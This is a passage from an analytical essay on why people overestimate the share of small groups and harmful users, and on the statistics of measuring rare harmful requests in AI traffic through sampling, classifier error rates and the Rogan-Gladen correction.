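If people hedge because they are uncertain, those who know more should hedge less. Marghetis and colleagues gave respondents five questions on politics and four on numerical risk. People who did better on either test had a higher g. No demographic variable, including education, had a significant effect, although income came close. The analysis controlled for both test scores, so education may still matter by making people more numerate or better informed about politics.

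The coefficients for political knowledge and numeracy were only 0.04 each. Among the four people whose answers the paper plots, the weights differ by nearly 0.5, so an employer probably couldn't use two short tests to predict how much a particular employee hedges.

#### The smallest groups

The model fits less well for very small groups, which matter most for AI misuse. The table compares respondents' average guesses with the model's predictions.

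| Group (United States) | True share | Average guess | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistani | 0.1% | 5.0% | 3.6% |
| Japanese | 0.2% | 7.3% | 4.9% |
| Colombian | 0.3% | 6.9% | 5.6% |
| Living with HIV (aged 13 or over) | 0.4% | 9.3% | 5.9% |
| Muslim | 0.9% | 10.6% | 8.1% |
| Asian | 5.4% | 14.6% | 16.7% |

For all five groups below 1%, the average guess was between 1.2 and 1.6 times the prediction. A few very high answers may have pulled the averages up, or people may really perceive these groups as larger than they are.

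The study by Marghetis and colleagues also provides no evidence for shares below 0.1%. They replaced answers of 0% with 0.1% because the log-odds of zero are infinite. Applying the formula to something that occurs in 0.01% of conversations would extend it to shares ten times smaller than any in the study.

The weight also varies between surveys. With m at 50%, YouGov's average guess of 27% for Muslims implies a g of about 0.22, and its average guesses for transgender adults and adults with a high school degree imply 0.26 and 0.30. All are well below the 0.5 in Marghetis and colleagues' sample, where the average guess for Muslims was less than 11%. The difference may come from who answered, the encouragement to use decimals, or a larger number of extreme answers in YouGov's data. For a true share of 0.15%, lowering the weight from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the estimate from 3.7% to 16%.

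#### Laboratory evidence

Surveys can show that uncertain people hedge more, but they can't easily show that uncertainty causes the hedging. In *Scaling Uncertainty in Visual Perception and Estimation Tasks*, Schille-Hudson and Landy addressed this problem with two experiments that varied how uncertain people were about quantities of dots. Their abstract reports that the results supported the model's core assumption.

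Other laboratory work suggests that g may not be a fixed trait. Medical Xpress (2020) reports on a model by Zhang, Ren and Maloney in which the way people represent probabilities depends on the range they meet in a task. According to the article, the brain can cover a wide range only by being less accurate. Marghetis and colleagues' respondents dealt with shares from 0.1% to 99.9%. Someone who only compares rates below 1% might represent them differently, and so have a different g.

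Some people don't hedge at all. *Individual differences in the perception of probability* compared people's probability forecasts with the statistically correct ones. A parameter that plays the same role as g ranged from 0.41 to 1.82 across participants. A value above 1 means the person's answers were more extreme than the evidence justified, so correcting for hedging would make those answers worse.

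### Attention and memory

In the rescaling model, people can perceive a group's size correctly and still report it wrongly. Supporters of the salience account think people also misperceive the size.

In *Minority salience and the overestimation of individuals from minority groups*, Kardosh, Sklar and colleagues (2022) ran 12 experiments with 942 participants and found that people overestimated the size of the minority group in both perception and memory. The researchers controlled the proportions of Black and White faces they showed, so they knew exactly what each participant had seen. When 95% of the faces were White, participants estimated about 83% on average, according to Scientific American's *People Think Minority Groups Are Bigger Than They Really Are*. The estimates were not associated with participants' existing attitudes.

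This means participants judged a 5% minority to be about 17%. The rescaling formula, with g = 0.5 and m = 50%, gives 19% for the same share. The result therefore fits either account, even though it comes from an experiment on perception.

Eye movements provide more direct evidence. In *Oversampling of minority categories drives misperceptions of group compositions*, Khaw, Kranton and Huettel (2021) briefly showed people groups of men and women and asked them to estimate the proportions. People overestimated small proportions and underestimated large ones, as usual. Eye tracking at intervals of less than a second showed that they looked disproportionately at members of the minority.

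Suppose a room contains 4 women and 16 men, and an observer looks at each woman twice as often as at each man. Women then get 8 of every 24 looks, or 33%, although they are 20% of the people. The odds in the observer's looks are 8 to 16, double the true odds of 4 to 16.

#### One equation for both accounts

Brower and Landy add exactly this kind of distortion to the rescaling model. They multiply the true odds by a bias factor b before the person hedges. With m at 50%, this gives

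odds(e) = (b × odds(p))^g

A value of b above 1 means people perceive a group as larger than it is. The cause could be salience, or the contact and news coverage that Eminente and colleagues linked to overestimation.

Brower and Landy point out that a single guess isn't enough to separate bias from uncertainty. Someone who answers 9.1% for a group of 1% may perceive the group correctly but hedge (g = 0.5), or may be completely certain (g = 1) but perceive about ten times as many members as there are.

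Asking about many groups only partly helps to tell the two mechanisms apart. If b is the same for every group, it raises all the estimates by the same amount on the log-odds scale, whereas hedging pulls high and low estimates toward the middle. But the salience account suggests that b is larger for rarer groups, in which case it would raise estimates of the smallest shares the most, much as hedging does. Kardosh and Sklar accept that both mechanisms may produce similar mathematical predictions for surveys.

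Brower and Landy fitted their equation to Ipsos polls from 2014 to 2016, the last of which covered 33 countries. They found little sign of bias in estimates of Muslim populations, whose true shares ranged from 0.1% to 20%, but people perceived computer access as more common than it is. Ipsos conducted the polls online, so the respondents all had access and probably knew many others who did. This is an example of selected exposure, which a model that explained everything by hedging would not capture.

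People can also underestimate a group's size. In most countries, they underestimated how common both obesity and happiness were, even after the model allowed for hedging. They may not have used the medical definition of obesity, in which case they were estimating the size of a different group.

Memory research gives another reason to expect bias in either direction. *Memory and Probability* (Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues, 2021) presents a model in which people judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. When asked about floods as a cause of death, people recall floods and similar disasters too readily and struggle to recall the many unrelated ways of dying, so they overestimate floods. They underestimate botulism when nobody mentions it, because it is so unlike a typical cause of death that it may not come to mind at all. People could likewise overestimate a rare kind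 of AI misuse when asked about it and underestimate it otherwise.

#### Faces or brightness

Kardosh and colleagues also argued that social knowledge strengthens the effect. In their fifth experiment, White American participants overestimated the proportion of the less common faces more when those faces were Black than when they were White. The researchers attributed this to participants' knowledge that Black people are a minority in American society.

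Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals*, suspected that the asymmetry arose because the faces had appeared on a white background, against which darker faces stand out more. They repeated the experiment with 199 people, using a white background for some and a black one for others, and found that the asymmetry depended on the background. In further experiments with 195 people, they got the same pattern with dark and light grey discs, about which people have no social knowledge.

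Kardosh, Sklar and Hassin (2022), in *Reply to Gayet et al*, defended salience as both a social and a cognitive phenomenon. Kardosh and Sklar later cited that reply for a preregistered replication in which people again overestimated a Black minority more than a White one of the same size. The replication makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it answers the objection only if the two kinds of face were equally visible against the background.

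Gayet and colleagues say it is well established that people overestimate rare things in general, even a few blue marbles among many red ones. Their criticism weakens the claim about social knowledge, but it doesn't rule out that any rare item in a display attracts more than its share of attention.

### Estimates above 50%

In February 2026, Kardosh and Sklar published a letter disputing Guay and colleagues' account. Their main evidence comes from two of the 2022 experiments, in which 45% of the faces shown were Black but participants' average estimates were significantly above 50%.

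Hedging alone can't produce this result if the typical value is 50% or less. The estimate is a weighted average of the true share and the typical value on the log-odds scale, so it lies between them. If the true share is 45% and the typical value is 50%, the estimate can't be higher than 50%. To reach an estimate of 55% with g = 0.5, a participant would need a typical value of about 65%, which is a strange value to expect for a minority.

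The argument is sound, but it rules out only the version of the model in which perception is accurate. Landy and colleagues used that version to see how much error hedging could explain, and they wrote that one could easily adapt it to include biased perceptions. In Brower and Landy's equation, the estimate for a 45% group exceeds 50% when b exceeds about 1.22, so a participant would only have to give each Black face about 22% more weight than each White one.

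How much salience adds to the errors in surveys depends on the size of b. If b is 2 and g is 0.5, the equation gives an estimate of 56% for the 45% group and 12% for a 1% group. Hedging alone would give 9.1% for the 1% group, so it would still account for most of the error there. This calculation would understate the role of salience if b rises as groups get rarer, and the 45% experiments can't show whether it does.

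Participants might also have given the darker faces more weight if those faces stood out more against the background, as Gayet and colleagues argued about the fifth experiment. That would still be a distortion of perception, but brightness would be the cause, so it would tell us little about how people perceive minorities.

Kardosh and Sklar's letter also returns to the finding that participants overestimated Black faces more than White faces when each made up 25% of a display. The basic rescaling formula doesn't distinguish two groups of equal size unless people have a higher typical value for one of them. But it doesn't distinguish dark discs from light ones either, so this evidence is weaker than the estimates above 50% as long as the visual explanation remains possible.

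Guay and colleagues don't appear to have replied in print. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because Kardosh and Sklar accept that both mechanisms probably contribute. For example, they say that when people estimate what proportion of the population lives east of the Mississippi, salience is minimal and hedging may still cause errors. They think salience matters more when people judge from experience and memory, as someone whose job is reading users' conversations would.

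### People who have seen accurate data

Someone who knows the exact figure has no reason to hedge, so g is 1 and the rescaling model predicts a correct answer. The salience account predicts the same, because people reading a percentage have no rare faces to notice. In another of the 2022 experiments, Kardosh and colleagues told some participants the true proportions and let others rely on what they had seen. Scientific American reports that average support for a programme to improve diversity was 74.5 among those who were told the proportions and 71.07 among the others. The difference is small, but it suggests that participants who had the figures relied on them partly in place of their impressions.

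If a person half remembers a rate of 0.15% that they saw on a dashboard months ago, the rescaling model with g = 0.8 predicts that they will answer 0.55%, nearly four times too high. On the salience account, the size of the error would depend on what the person has seen since, and a few memorable cases of misuse could increase it further.

Regular work with small rates might also change what a person considers typical. Suppose someone's typical value is 1% instead of 50%, and their g is 0.5. For a true share of 0.15%, they would answer 0.39% instead of 3.7%. For a true share of 5%, they would answer about 2.3%, which is too low. Hedging leads to overestimates only when the true share is below the typical value, so whether an expert overestimates or underestimates a share depends on the rates they are used to.

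A change in the typical value affects guesses differently from a gain in knowledge. In YouGov's 2025 experiment, a short text about percentages lowered people's guesses for both small and large groups, as a lower typical value would. A gain in knowledge, meaning a higher g, would have brought the guesses for both closer to the truth.

The two accounts differ most clearly about people who have looked at a representative sample. If a reviewer reads 10,000 random conversations and 10 are harmful, the rate is 0.1%. If the reviewer remembers the whole sample accurately, the variance of the log-odds is about 1/10. If group sizes in general have a variance of 4 on the same scale (an invented value), then g is 4/4.1, or about 0.98, and with m = 50% the reviewer's estimate is 0.12%. A survey respondent with g = 0.5 would say 3.1%. On the rescaling model, then, even a modest number of remembered cases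 should remove most of the error.

Suppose instead that the reviewer doesn't hedge, but each harmful conversation has twice as much weight in memory as a harmless one. The estimate is then 0.2%. If the reviewer read a million conversations, hedging would add almost nothing to the estimate, but the error from salience would stay the same, because harmful conversations would still count double.

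## What the public believes about harmful users online

Few of the groups in these surveys are defined by doing harm. *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (Lee, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) covers people who do harm, so its evidence is closer to the misuse of AI. The team, which is not the one that modelled homophily, ran three surveys with a total of 1,090 US adults between June 2023 and April 2024.

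### The guesses and the measured shares

In the first survey, 295 people read how researchers had measured toxic comments on the discussion site Reddit, then guessed what share of active accounts had posted at least one over 18 months. They also read about a study of false news on Facebook and guessed how many users had shared any false articles and how many had shared ten or more. A second survey of 185 people repeated the Reddit question.

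| Share being guessed | Mean guess | Median guess | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit accounts with a severely toxic comment (first survey) | 38% | 30% | 3.1% |
| The same (second survey) | 45% | 45% | 3.1% |
| Facebook users who shared false news | 47% | 50% | 8.5% |
| Facebook users who shared ten or more false articles | 37% | 32% | under 0.5% |

Across all three surveys, the average guess for Reddit was 41%, about 13 times the measured share.

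The Reddit figure comes from *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* by Kumar, Hancock and colleagues (2022). They collected 2.2 billion comments from January 2020 to June 2021 and scored the English ones of moderate length with Google's Perspective API, a set of classifiers that rate a text's toxicity from 0 to 1. They called an account abusive if any of its comments scored above 0.9 for severe toxicity, and found 929,000 such accounts.

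The Facebook figure has a narrower basis. Guess, Nagler and Tucker (2019), in *Less than you think*, examined the profiles of 1,191 survey respondents who agreed to share their data, and counted links to 21 websites known for false stories during the 2016 US election. They found that 101 people (8.5%) had posted at least one such link, and 63 of them had posted exactly one. The count left out false stories from other websites and posts that people had since deleted. A participant who was thinking of false news in general would therefore have been right to guess more than 8.5%, though hardly as much as 47%.

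The two Facebook guesses also imply that nearly four in five people who share false news do so ten or more times, but the measured proportions put that figure below 6%. Participants seem to have had little idea how rare repeated sharing is.

The third survey was an experiment with 611 people. One group guessed the Reddit figure, then learned the true one along with two related findings. The other group read about how Reddit was founded. People who learned the true figure felt more positive and saw slightly less moral decline in the country, but were no less cynical about people in general. The correction was the measured figure itself, so the experiment provides no method for correcting guesses about something nobody has measured.

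### Accounts and comments

Lee and colleagues also asked participants what share of all Reddit comments, toxic or not, came from accounts that had posted something toxic. The average guess was 38%, close to the measured share of 33%, although participants overestimated how many such accounts there are by a factor of about 12.

Abusive accounts wrote about 600 comments on average over the 18 months, roughly 16 times as many as other accounts. This is partly because a single flagged comment is enough to define an account as abusive, and someone who writes 600 comments has many more chances to be flagged than someone who writes 40. Most of these people are not habitual abusers, since only 2.9% of comments in the typical abusive account were toxic.

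Lee and colleagues suggest that people see about as much toxic content as they expect, but attribute it to far too many users. The comparison of 38% with 33% is weak evidence for this, because the 33% includes everything the abusive accounts wrote, while toxic comments made up only 0.8% of all comments. Hardly anyone could have learned the 33% from using Reddit, since someone who reads a harmless comment about gardening can't tell that its author insulted a stranger last year. Participants gave almost the same average answer to both questions. Perhaps many of them assumed that abusive accounts post about as much as anyone else, and one of the two answers happened to be close. Some did expect these accounts to post more. Each person's guessed share of content was on average 2.6 times their guessed share of accounts, but the true ratio is about 11.

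The number of toxic comments is a better test of the suggestion. Kumar and colleagues found 1.7 million comments above the 0.9 threshold, on a site with about 30 million active accounts. Even if each comment had come from a different account, only 5.7% of accounts would have posted one. So a person who knew the number of comments, but wrongly believed that nobody posts more than one, would have guessed less than 6%.

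The suggestion fits participants' guesses much better under a looser definition of a toxic comment. For most of their analysis, Kumar and colleagues also counted comments that scored between 0.8 and 0.9 if they came from the same abusive accounts, which brought the total to 14 million. If those comments were scattered at random over 30 million accounts, about 37% of accounts would have at least one, which is close to what participants guessed. Participants may have pictured roughly this amount of toxicity and assumed that it was spread evenly, but only if they had a milder kind of comment in mind than the question described.

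Published figures make it easy to confuse how many people harmful content reaches with how much of it there is. The University of Pennsylvania's *What public discourse gets wrong about misinformation online* gives the example of Russian trolls, whose content reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook before the 2016 election but made up about 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds. Someone who estimated the share of content from the share of people reached could be wrong by a factor of thousands. The same mistake with OpenAI's user and message figures on emotional over-attachment would produce an error of a factor of five.

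### Recognising a toxic comment

Participants might have guessed high because they had a broader idea of toxicity than the classifier. The second survey tested this by showing people 20 real Reddit comments, half of which the classifier had labelled severely toxic, and asking them to identify those. Their average sensitivity score, d′, was 2.45, where zero means guessing at random. Someone with no bias toward either answer would get this score by spotting about 89% of the toxic comments and wrongly picking about 11% of the others. On average, participants were no more inclined than the classifier to call a comment toxic. Yet all but eight of the 185 overestimated the number of toxic accounts.

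Lee and colleagues conclude that a misunderstood definition doesn't explain the error, and the test supports this for clear cases. But if most of the ten harmless comments scored far below 0.9, people could have sorted them correctly without knowing how strict the threshold was. A comment that scores 0.7 is harder to sort, and comments like that matter most for the count.

People who are good at recognizing toxic comments can also greatly overestimate how common they are. If someone read ordinary Reddit comments, of which 0.8% are toxic, and made mistakes at the same rates as in the test, they would judge about 12% to be toxic, nearly all of them wrongly. Half the comments in the test were toxic, so the same error rates mattered little there. People probably make fewer mistakes with everyday comments about football or cooking, but wrongly flagging even 2% of harmless comments would more than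 triple the apparent share of toxic ones.

### Where the line is drawn

Lee and colleagues recounted the accounts in the original Reddit data at lower thresholds. The share of accounts that had posted a severely toxic comment rose from 3.1% at a threshold of 0.9 to 13.9% at 0.8, 20.6% at 0.7, 29.4% at 0.6 and 33.1% at 0.5. Participants' average guess of 41% was too high at every threshold, which the researchers present as a sign that their finding is robust.

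People overestimate how common harmful users are whether the classifier's cutoff is 0.9 or 0.5, but the lower cutoff shrinks the gap between guess and measurement from 38 percentage points to 8, and the ratio from 13 to 1.25. More than three-quarters of the apparent error therefore depends on a setting that the researchers chose. They told participants about the stricter cutoff, so 3.1% is the fairest comparison. But people who read a paragraph about a classifier may not be able to picture how much less often a comment scores 0.9 than 0.5.

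The 33.1% figure is not the true share under a looser definition either, because the classifier makes more mistakes at low thresholds. Kumar and colleagues had people check samples of flagged comments by hand. For accounts that had never scored above 0.9, the checkers judged only 29% of comments flagged at a threshold of 0.8 to be toxic, and 19% at 0.5. Those accounts make up 30 of the 33.1 percentage points. If each had just one flagged comment, only about a fifth of them would have posted something toxic, and the overall share of toxic accounts would be roughly 9%. The share would be higher if many of them had several flagged comments.

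The strict threshold has the opposite fault of underestimating the total, as Kumar and colleagues warn. They chose it for its precision, the share of flagged comments that really are toxic. They had tested the classifier on a public set of 16,000 Reddit comments, each rated by five people. At a threshold of 0.9, its precision was 75%, but its F1 score, which also accounts for missed comments, was only 0.02. Those two figures imply that the classifier caught about 1% of the comments that the raters considered at least moderately toxic.

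An account could post moderately toxic comments for months without being counted in the 3.1%, and it is unknown how many did. The figure is a sound measure of the share of accounts that posted extreme comments this classifier can catch. Participants may instead have been thinking of how many people are unpleasant on Reddit, which the figure estimates poorly.

### Time spent online

Neither time spent on Reddit nor time on social media in general predicted how accurate people's guesses were. If each toxic comment people saw raised their estimate, heavy users should have been the furthest off. This is evidence against that simple version of the exposure explanation, although a sample of 295 could have missed a modest effect.

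*The Friendship Paradox and Systematic Biases in Perceptions and Social Norms* (2016) argues that people judge what is normal from a skewed sample, because popular people appear in many others' social circles. On Reddit, busy accounts are overrepresented in the same way. Abusive accounts were 3.1% of all accounts over 18 months, but 15.4% of those active during three days in May 2020. They also made up, on average, 29.6% of the accounts with which a non-abusive account exchanged replies. Reading more gives someone a larger sample but not a more representative one, so there is no reason to expect heavy users' estimates to be more accurate.

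That may be a reason not to trust experience to correct a guess, but it can't be the whole explanation here. Readers see comments rather than account histories, and would have to suspect many of the people they come across. People who rarely use Reddit must also have got their impression from somewhere else. Lee and colleagues point to negative media coverage of social media, though they didn't measure how much of it their participants had seen. Their suggestion would fit the link that Eminente and colleagues found between remembered news coverage and overestimates of people of colour.

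### Whether hedging is enough

Lee and colleagues also mention hedging as a possible cause. In the rescaling model, if the typical value is 50%, the weight g that a person gives to what they perceive is the log-odds of their guess divided by the log-odds of the true share. The pooled guess of 41.5% has log-odds of −0.345, and the measured 3.1% has log-odds of −3.44, so g is about 0.10. If hedging were the only cause, participants would have relied almost entirely on a general idea of typical group sizes.

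The estimate of g depends on which average is used. The first survey's median of 30% gives a g of about 0.25, but the second survey's median of 45% gives only 0.06. These medians are too far apart for either to be a reliable basis for a correction. Medians may still be preferable to means, since *Unrealistic comparative optimism* notes that random error alone raises the mean guess for a rare event. For false news on Facebook, the median guess was exactly 50%, which makes g zero, the value it would have if the typical participant knew nothing about the matter.

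Gay and lesbian people make up 3% of US adults, almost the same as the share of Reddit accounts that are toxic. Respondents to YouGov's survey guessed 30% for this group on average, which gives a g of 0.24. The guess for toxic Reddit accounts was higher, at 41.5%. People may hedge more about Reddit accounts because they are less certain about them than about a group that includes their friends and relatives. Or they may hedge about equally and perceive toxic accounts as more common than they are. With g at 0.24, a guess of 41.5% requires a perceived share of about 20%, more than six times the measured share.

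Brower and Landy showed that a single guess can't separate these possibilities, and Lee and colleagues asked about too few kinds of behaviour to fit the model properly. Hedging probably explains a good part of the error, since it also does for groups that nobody fears or notices. It is less convincing as the only explanation. It can reproduce any answer between the true share and 50%, so the fact that it fits these answers is little evidence for it, and a weight of 0.10 is lower than any the earlier surveys suggest.

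All these weights also depend on 3.1% being the right figure, and that figure changes with the classifier's threshold. If the share is measured at a threshold of 0.7, the same guess of 41.5% gives a g of 0.26, close to the value for YouGov's respondents. At 0.5, it gives a g of 0.49, about the same as in Marghetis and colleagues' sample, and ordinary hedging would explain the whole error.

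## How developers measure harmful requests in their own traffic

Developers count harmful requests with classifiers much like the one that put the share of toxic Reddit accounts at 3% or 33%, depending on its threshold. Unlike survey respondents, developers have logs, but nobody can read them all. To estimate the share of last week's conversations that contained a harmful request, a developer has to take a sample, label it and correct for labelling mistakes. When the rate is small, several of these steps can change the estimate by a factor of two or more.

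### The unit and the period

The developer first has to choose what to count, such as users or messages. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of users active in a given week and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Its figures on suicide, 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, are harder to compare because the user figure covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

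The share of users who send harmful requests also depends on the period measured. If 0.1% of users send one each week, and they are different people every time, about 5% of users will have sent one within a year. If the same people do it every week, the yearly figure is still 0.1%. The share of conversations that contain a harmful request doesn't grow with the period in this way.

Social platforms often count views instead. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest does this every day. Pinterest defines prevalence as the share of all views that go to violating content. Suppose 1 image in 1,000 breaks the rules, but people view it 1,000 times and each of the others once. Violating content is then 0.1% of images but about 50% of views. A chatbot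 conversation usually has only one reader, so the two measures would differ little, and the examples below count conversations.

### Drawing the sample

In a simple random sample, every conversation has the same chance of selection. If 0.1% of conversations are harmful, a sample of 10,000 should contain about 10 harmful ones, but chance alone could make it 4 or 17. The estimate could therefore be 0.04% or 0.17% even if every conversation is labelled correctly. It also covers only traffic the developer has logged, so it leaves out conversations with models that people run on their own computers.

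Harmful conversations may exist even when a random sample contains none. If their true share is p, the chance that n random conversations include no harmful one is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is the usual upper limit on p at 95% confidence. For 10,000 conversations, the limit is 0.03%.

According to The Next Web, Anthropic's staff read the 62 unexplained transcripts that a model had flagged among 133 million contractor exchanges. They could learn little from these about the exchanges the model didn't flag. If staff had also read 10,000 unflagged exchanges at random and found nothing harmful, the upper limit would still be about 40,000 harmful exchanges.

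The limit of 3/n assumes that whoever labels the sample recognises every harmful conversation. If they recognise only one in five, the limit rises to 15/n. If nobody knows what share they recognise, the sample gives no limit. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language model that checked the work of AI agents and reported no failures in one set of conversations. Without human labels, that result is compatible with any true failure rate.

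Stratified sampling makes better use of reviewers' time. The developer divides conversations into groups, samples some groups more heavily than others, and weights each group's result by that group's share of the traffic. Suppose a rough classifier marks 1% of conversations as suspicious, and 8% of these are harmful, compared with 0.02% of the rest. The overall rate is about 0.1%. Reviewers who read 1,000 conversations from each group will find about 80 harmful ones in the suspicious group and probably none in the other. If so, their estimate is 0.01 × 8% + 0.99 × 0%, or 0.08%.

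A simple random sample of 2,000 would have contained only about two harmful conversations. Stratifying lowers the standard error from 0.07 to 0.045 percentage points. Nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 99% of conversations that the classifier didn't mark, so reading more of the marked ones would hardly help. Finding no harmful conversations among 1,000 unmarked ones leaves an upper limit of 0.3% on the harmful share of unmarked conversations, which is three times the true prevalence in the whole traffic.

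Pinterest uses a continuous version of the same idea. An item's chance of selection rises with its number of views and with a risk score from the company's safety models. Pinterest then divides each sampled item's contribution to the estimate by that chance, so that items with high scores don't inflate the result. Over a year of daily runs, this made violating items 6 to 11 times more common in the samples. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, this use of the score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Relying on the score much more heavily made the interval 2.9 times wider than the narrowed one, because violating items with low scores were then rarely sampled but had a very large weight when they were.

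### Labelling the sample

Pinterest uses a language model to label each sampled item according to the written policy. Dobi and colleagues report that this is about 15 times faster than human review and costs less than a tenth as much. The labelling model is separate from the models that enforce the rules, so a stricter enforcement threshold doesn't by itself change how the company labels the sample.

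OpenAI lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching (which compares files with known illegal ones) among the tools it uses to find cases to assess. To calculate prevalence from the number of cases these tools find, OpenAI would need to know how many they miss and how many they flag wrongly.

Two numbers describe these mistakes. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of truly harmful items that a labeller flags. Specificity is the share of harmless items that it leaves unflagged. To estimate them, the developer has people label some of the same items and treats their labels as the truth. Pinterest uses the majority vote of three human reviews for this. That is still an approximation, since a majority of three differs measurably from a single reviewer.

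Sensitivity can be very low. For *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 700 incidents involving chatbots and similar systems, and collected 68 unsafe conversations from public reports. They made a safe version of each by rewriting the AI's replies. They then tested ten moderation systems and three general-purpose language models instructed to act as moderators on both sets. The table shows some of the results.

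| System | Unsafe conversations flagged (of 68) | Safe conversations flagged (of 68) |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 7 (10%) | 0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 (12%) | 0 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 (49%) | 1 (1%) |
| LLM Guard | 52 (76%) | 35 (51%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 (88%) | 3 (4%) |
| GPT-4o | 61 (90%) | 5 (7%) |

(The false positive rates in the paper differ from these percentages because they are shares of all flagged conversations. Specificity depends on the share of safe conversations flagged, as in the table.)

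Perspective, the classifier behind the Reddit figure, missed nine in ten of the unsafe conversations. But more than a third of the incidents involved false or invented information, which a tool for detecting insults or threats can't be expected to catch. Deliberate abuse by users caused only 15% of the incidents. The results therefore don't show what share of harmful requests these tools catch, and Le Jeune and colleagues warn against using such a small collection as a quantitative benchmark.

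The test is also too small to show that a tool has high specificity. By the 3/n rule, a tool that wrongly flags none of 68 safe conversations could still have a false positive rate of about 4%. At a prevalence of 0.1%, that rate would produce about 40 false alarms for every harmful conversation. Half of the conversations in the test were unsafe, so its results have the same weakness as those from the test in which people sorted Reddit comments. GPT-4o was right about 92% of the conversations it flagged, but with the same error rates and a prevalence of 0.1%, only about 1% of its flags would be correct.

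### Correcting for the labeller's mistakes

The share of conversations that a labeller flags includes some harmful ones and some false alarms. If p is the true prevalence,

flagged share = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

If the prevalence is 0.1% and the labeller has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.5%, then 1,000 of every million conversations are harmful, and the labeller flags 900 of them. It also flags 0.5% of the 999,000 harmless ones, which is 4,995. The 5,895 flagged conversations are 0.59% of the total, and only about 15% of them are harmful. A developer that reported the flagged share as the prevalence would report almost six times the true figure.

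Solving the equation for p gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

p = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.005895 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.995 − 1), or 0.000895/0.895, which equals the true prevalence of 0.1%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends the same correction when language models grade other models' replies.

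The formula gives the correct prevalence if the developer knows the sensitivity and specificity exactly. Throughout the next table, the true prevalence is 0.1%, the sensitivity is 90%, and the developer assumes a specificity of 99.5%.

| True specificity | Flagged share | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 99.4% | 0.69% | 0.21% |
| 99.5% | 0.59% | 0.10% |
| 99.6% | 0.49% | −0.01% |

If the specificity is a tenth of a percentage point worse than the developer thinks, the estimate is twice the truth. If it is a tenth of a point better, the estimate falls below zero, which is impossible for a prevalence. Lee, Zeng and colleagues cut off the confidence interval at zero in such cases. This is reasonable, but an interval that starts at 0% isn't evidence that harmful requests may be absent.

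Mistakes about sensitivity matter much less. If the developer assumes 80% when the true value is 90%, the estimate rises only from 0.10% to 0.11%. A developer measuring a rare kind of misuse should therefore devote most of the checking effort to harmless conversations rather than harmful ones.

The correction is far more reliable when the thing being measured is common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used a classifier to look for security weaknesses in add-ons for AI agents and found them in 26.1% of the add-ons. People checked 200 add-ons and estimated the classifier's sensitivity at 82.5% and its specificity at 94.2%, which gives a corrected prevalence of 26.5%. An error of 0.1 percentage points in the specificity would change that figure by only about 0.1 points. But if the true prevalence were 0.1%, the same classifier would flag 5.9% of add-ons, and nearly all of those would be false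 alarms.

*Catching One in Five* concludes that any rate from a labeller with low sensitivity is a large undercount. This is true only if the labeller produces very few false positives. With a sensitivity of 20%, a specificity of 99.5% and a prevalence of 0.1%, the flagged share would be 0.52%, about five times the true rate.

### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The developer never knows the specificity exactly, because it comes from a limited number of human labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues give a formula that includes this uncertainty. Write F for the flagged share among n conversations, and Se and Sp for sensitivity and specificity. If people have labelled m₀ harmless and m₁ harmful conversations to estimate those two numbers, then

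variance of p = [F(1 − F)/n + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Suppose a model labels a million conversations with the error rates of the earlier example, and people have checked 5,000 harmless and 200 harmful ones. The standard error is about 0.11 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from below zero to 0.32%. More than 99% of the variance comes from uncertainty about the model's specificity, so having the model label another million conversations would not noticeably narrow the interval.

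To bring the margin down to ±0.05 percentage points, people would have to check roughly 108,000 harmless conversations. But if they labelled that many random conversations, the developer could count the harmful ones directly, with a margin of about ±0.02 points. With this classifier, a direct count is therefore a better use of the human labels than a correction. The corrected estimate is more precise only when the false positive rate is below the prevalence, which is hard to achieve when only one in a thousand conversations is harmful.

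The developer can also combine the two kinds of label. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes PPI++, a method that starts with the share of requests people found harmful in the sample they labeled. It adjusts this share up or down depending on whether the model flags a larger or smaller share of the full traffic than of that sample. With the classifier from the example, this would narrow the margin of error by only about 7%, because most of the classifier's flags are false.

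Lee, Zeng and colleagues point out that such methods can become biased when the sample that people labelled differs from the traffic. The Rogan-Gladen formula avoids this bias as long as the classifier's sensitivity and specificity are the same in the sample and the traffic, but they may not be. For example, if a classifier tends to flag one harmless topic by mistake, its specificity falls whenever that topic becomes more popular.

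Changes over time are easier to measure than levels because constant errors mostly cancel out. In the example, if the true prevalence doubled to 0.2%, the flagged share would rise from 0.59% to 0.68%, an increase of about 15%. Pinterest would notice an increase of that size, because it labels enough items to detect weekly changes of 5% to 6.5% in its measured prevalence. But a drop in specificity from 99.5% to 99.4% would raise the flagged share by about as much.

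Pinterest therefore treats sudden rises as suspect until the language model has relabelled the same items and human experts have reviewed the violations that affect the estimate most. It normally uses the uncorrected share, but applies the Rogan-Gladen formula when the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured level. Dobi and colleagues say that experts who review the false positives usually find material close to what the policy forbids. Flagging such material is an error under the written policy but would be correct under a slightly stricter one.

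### Clio

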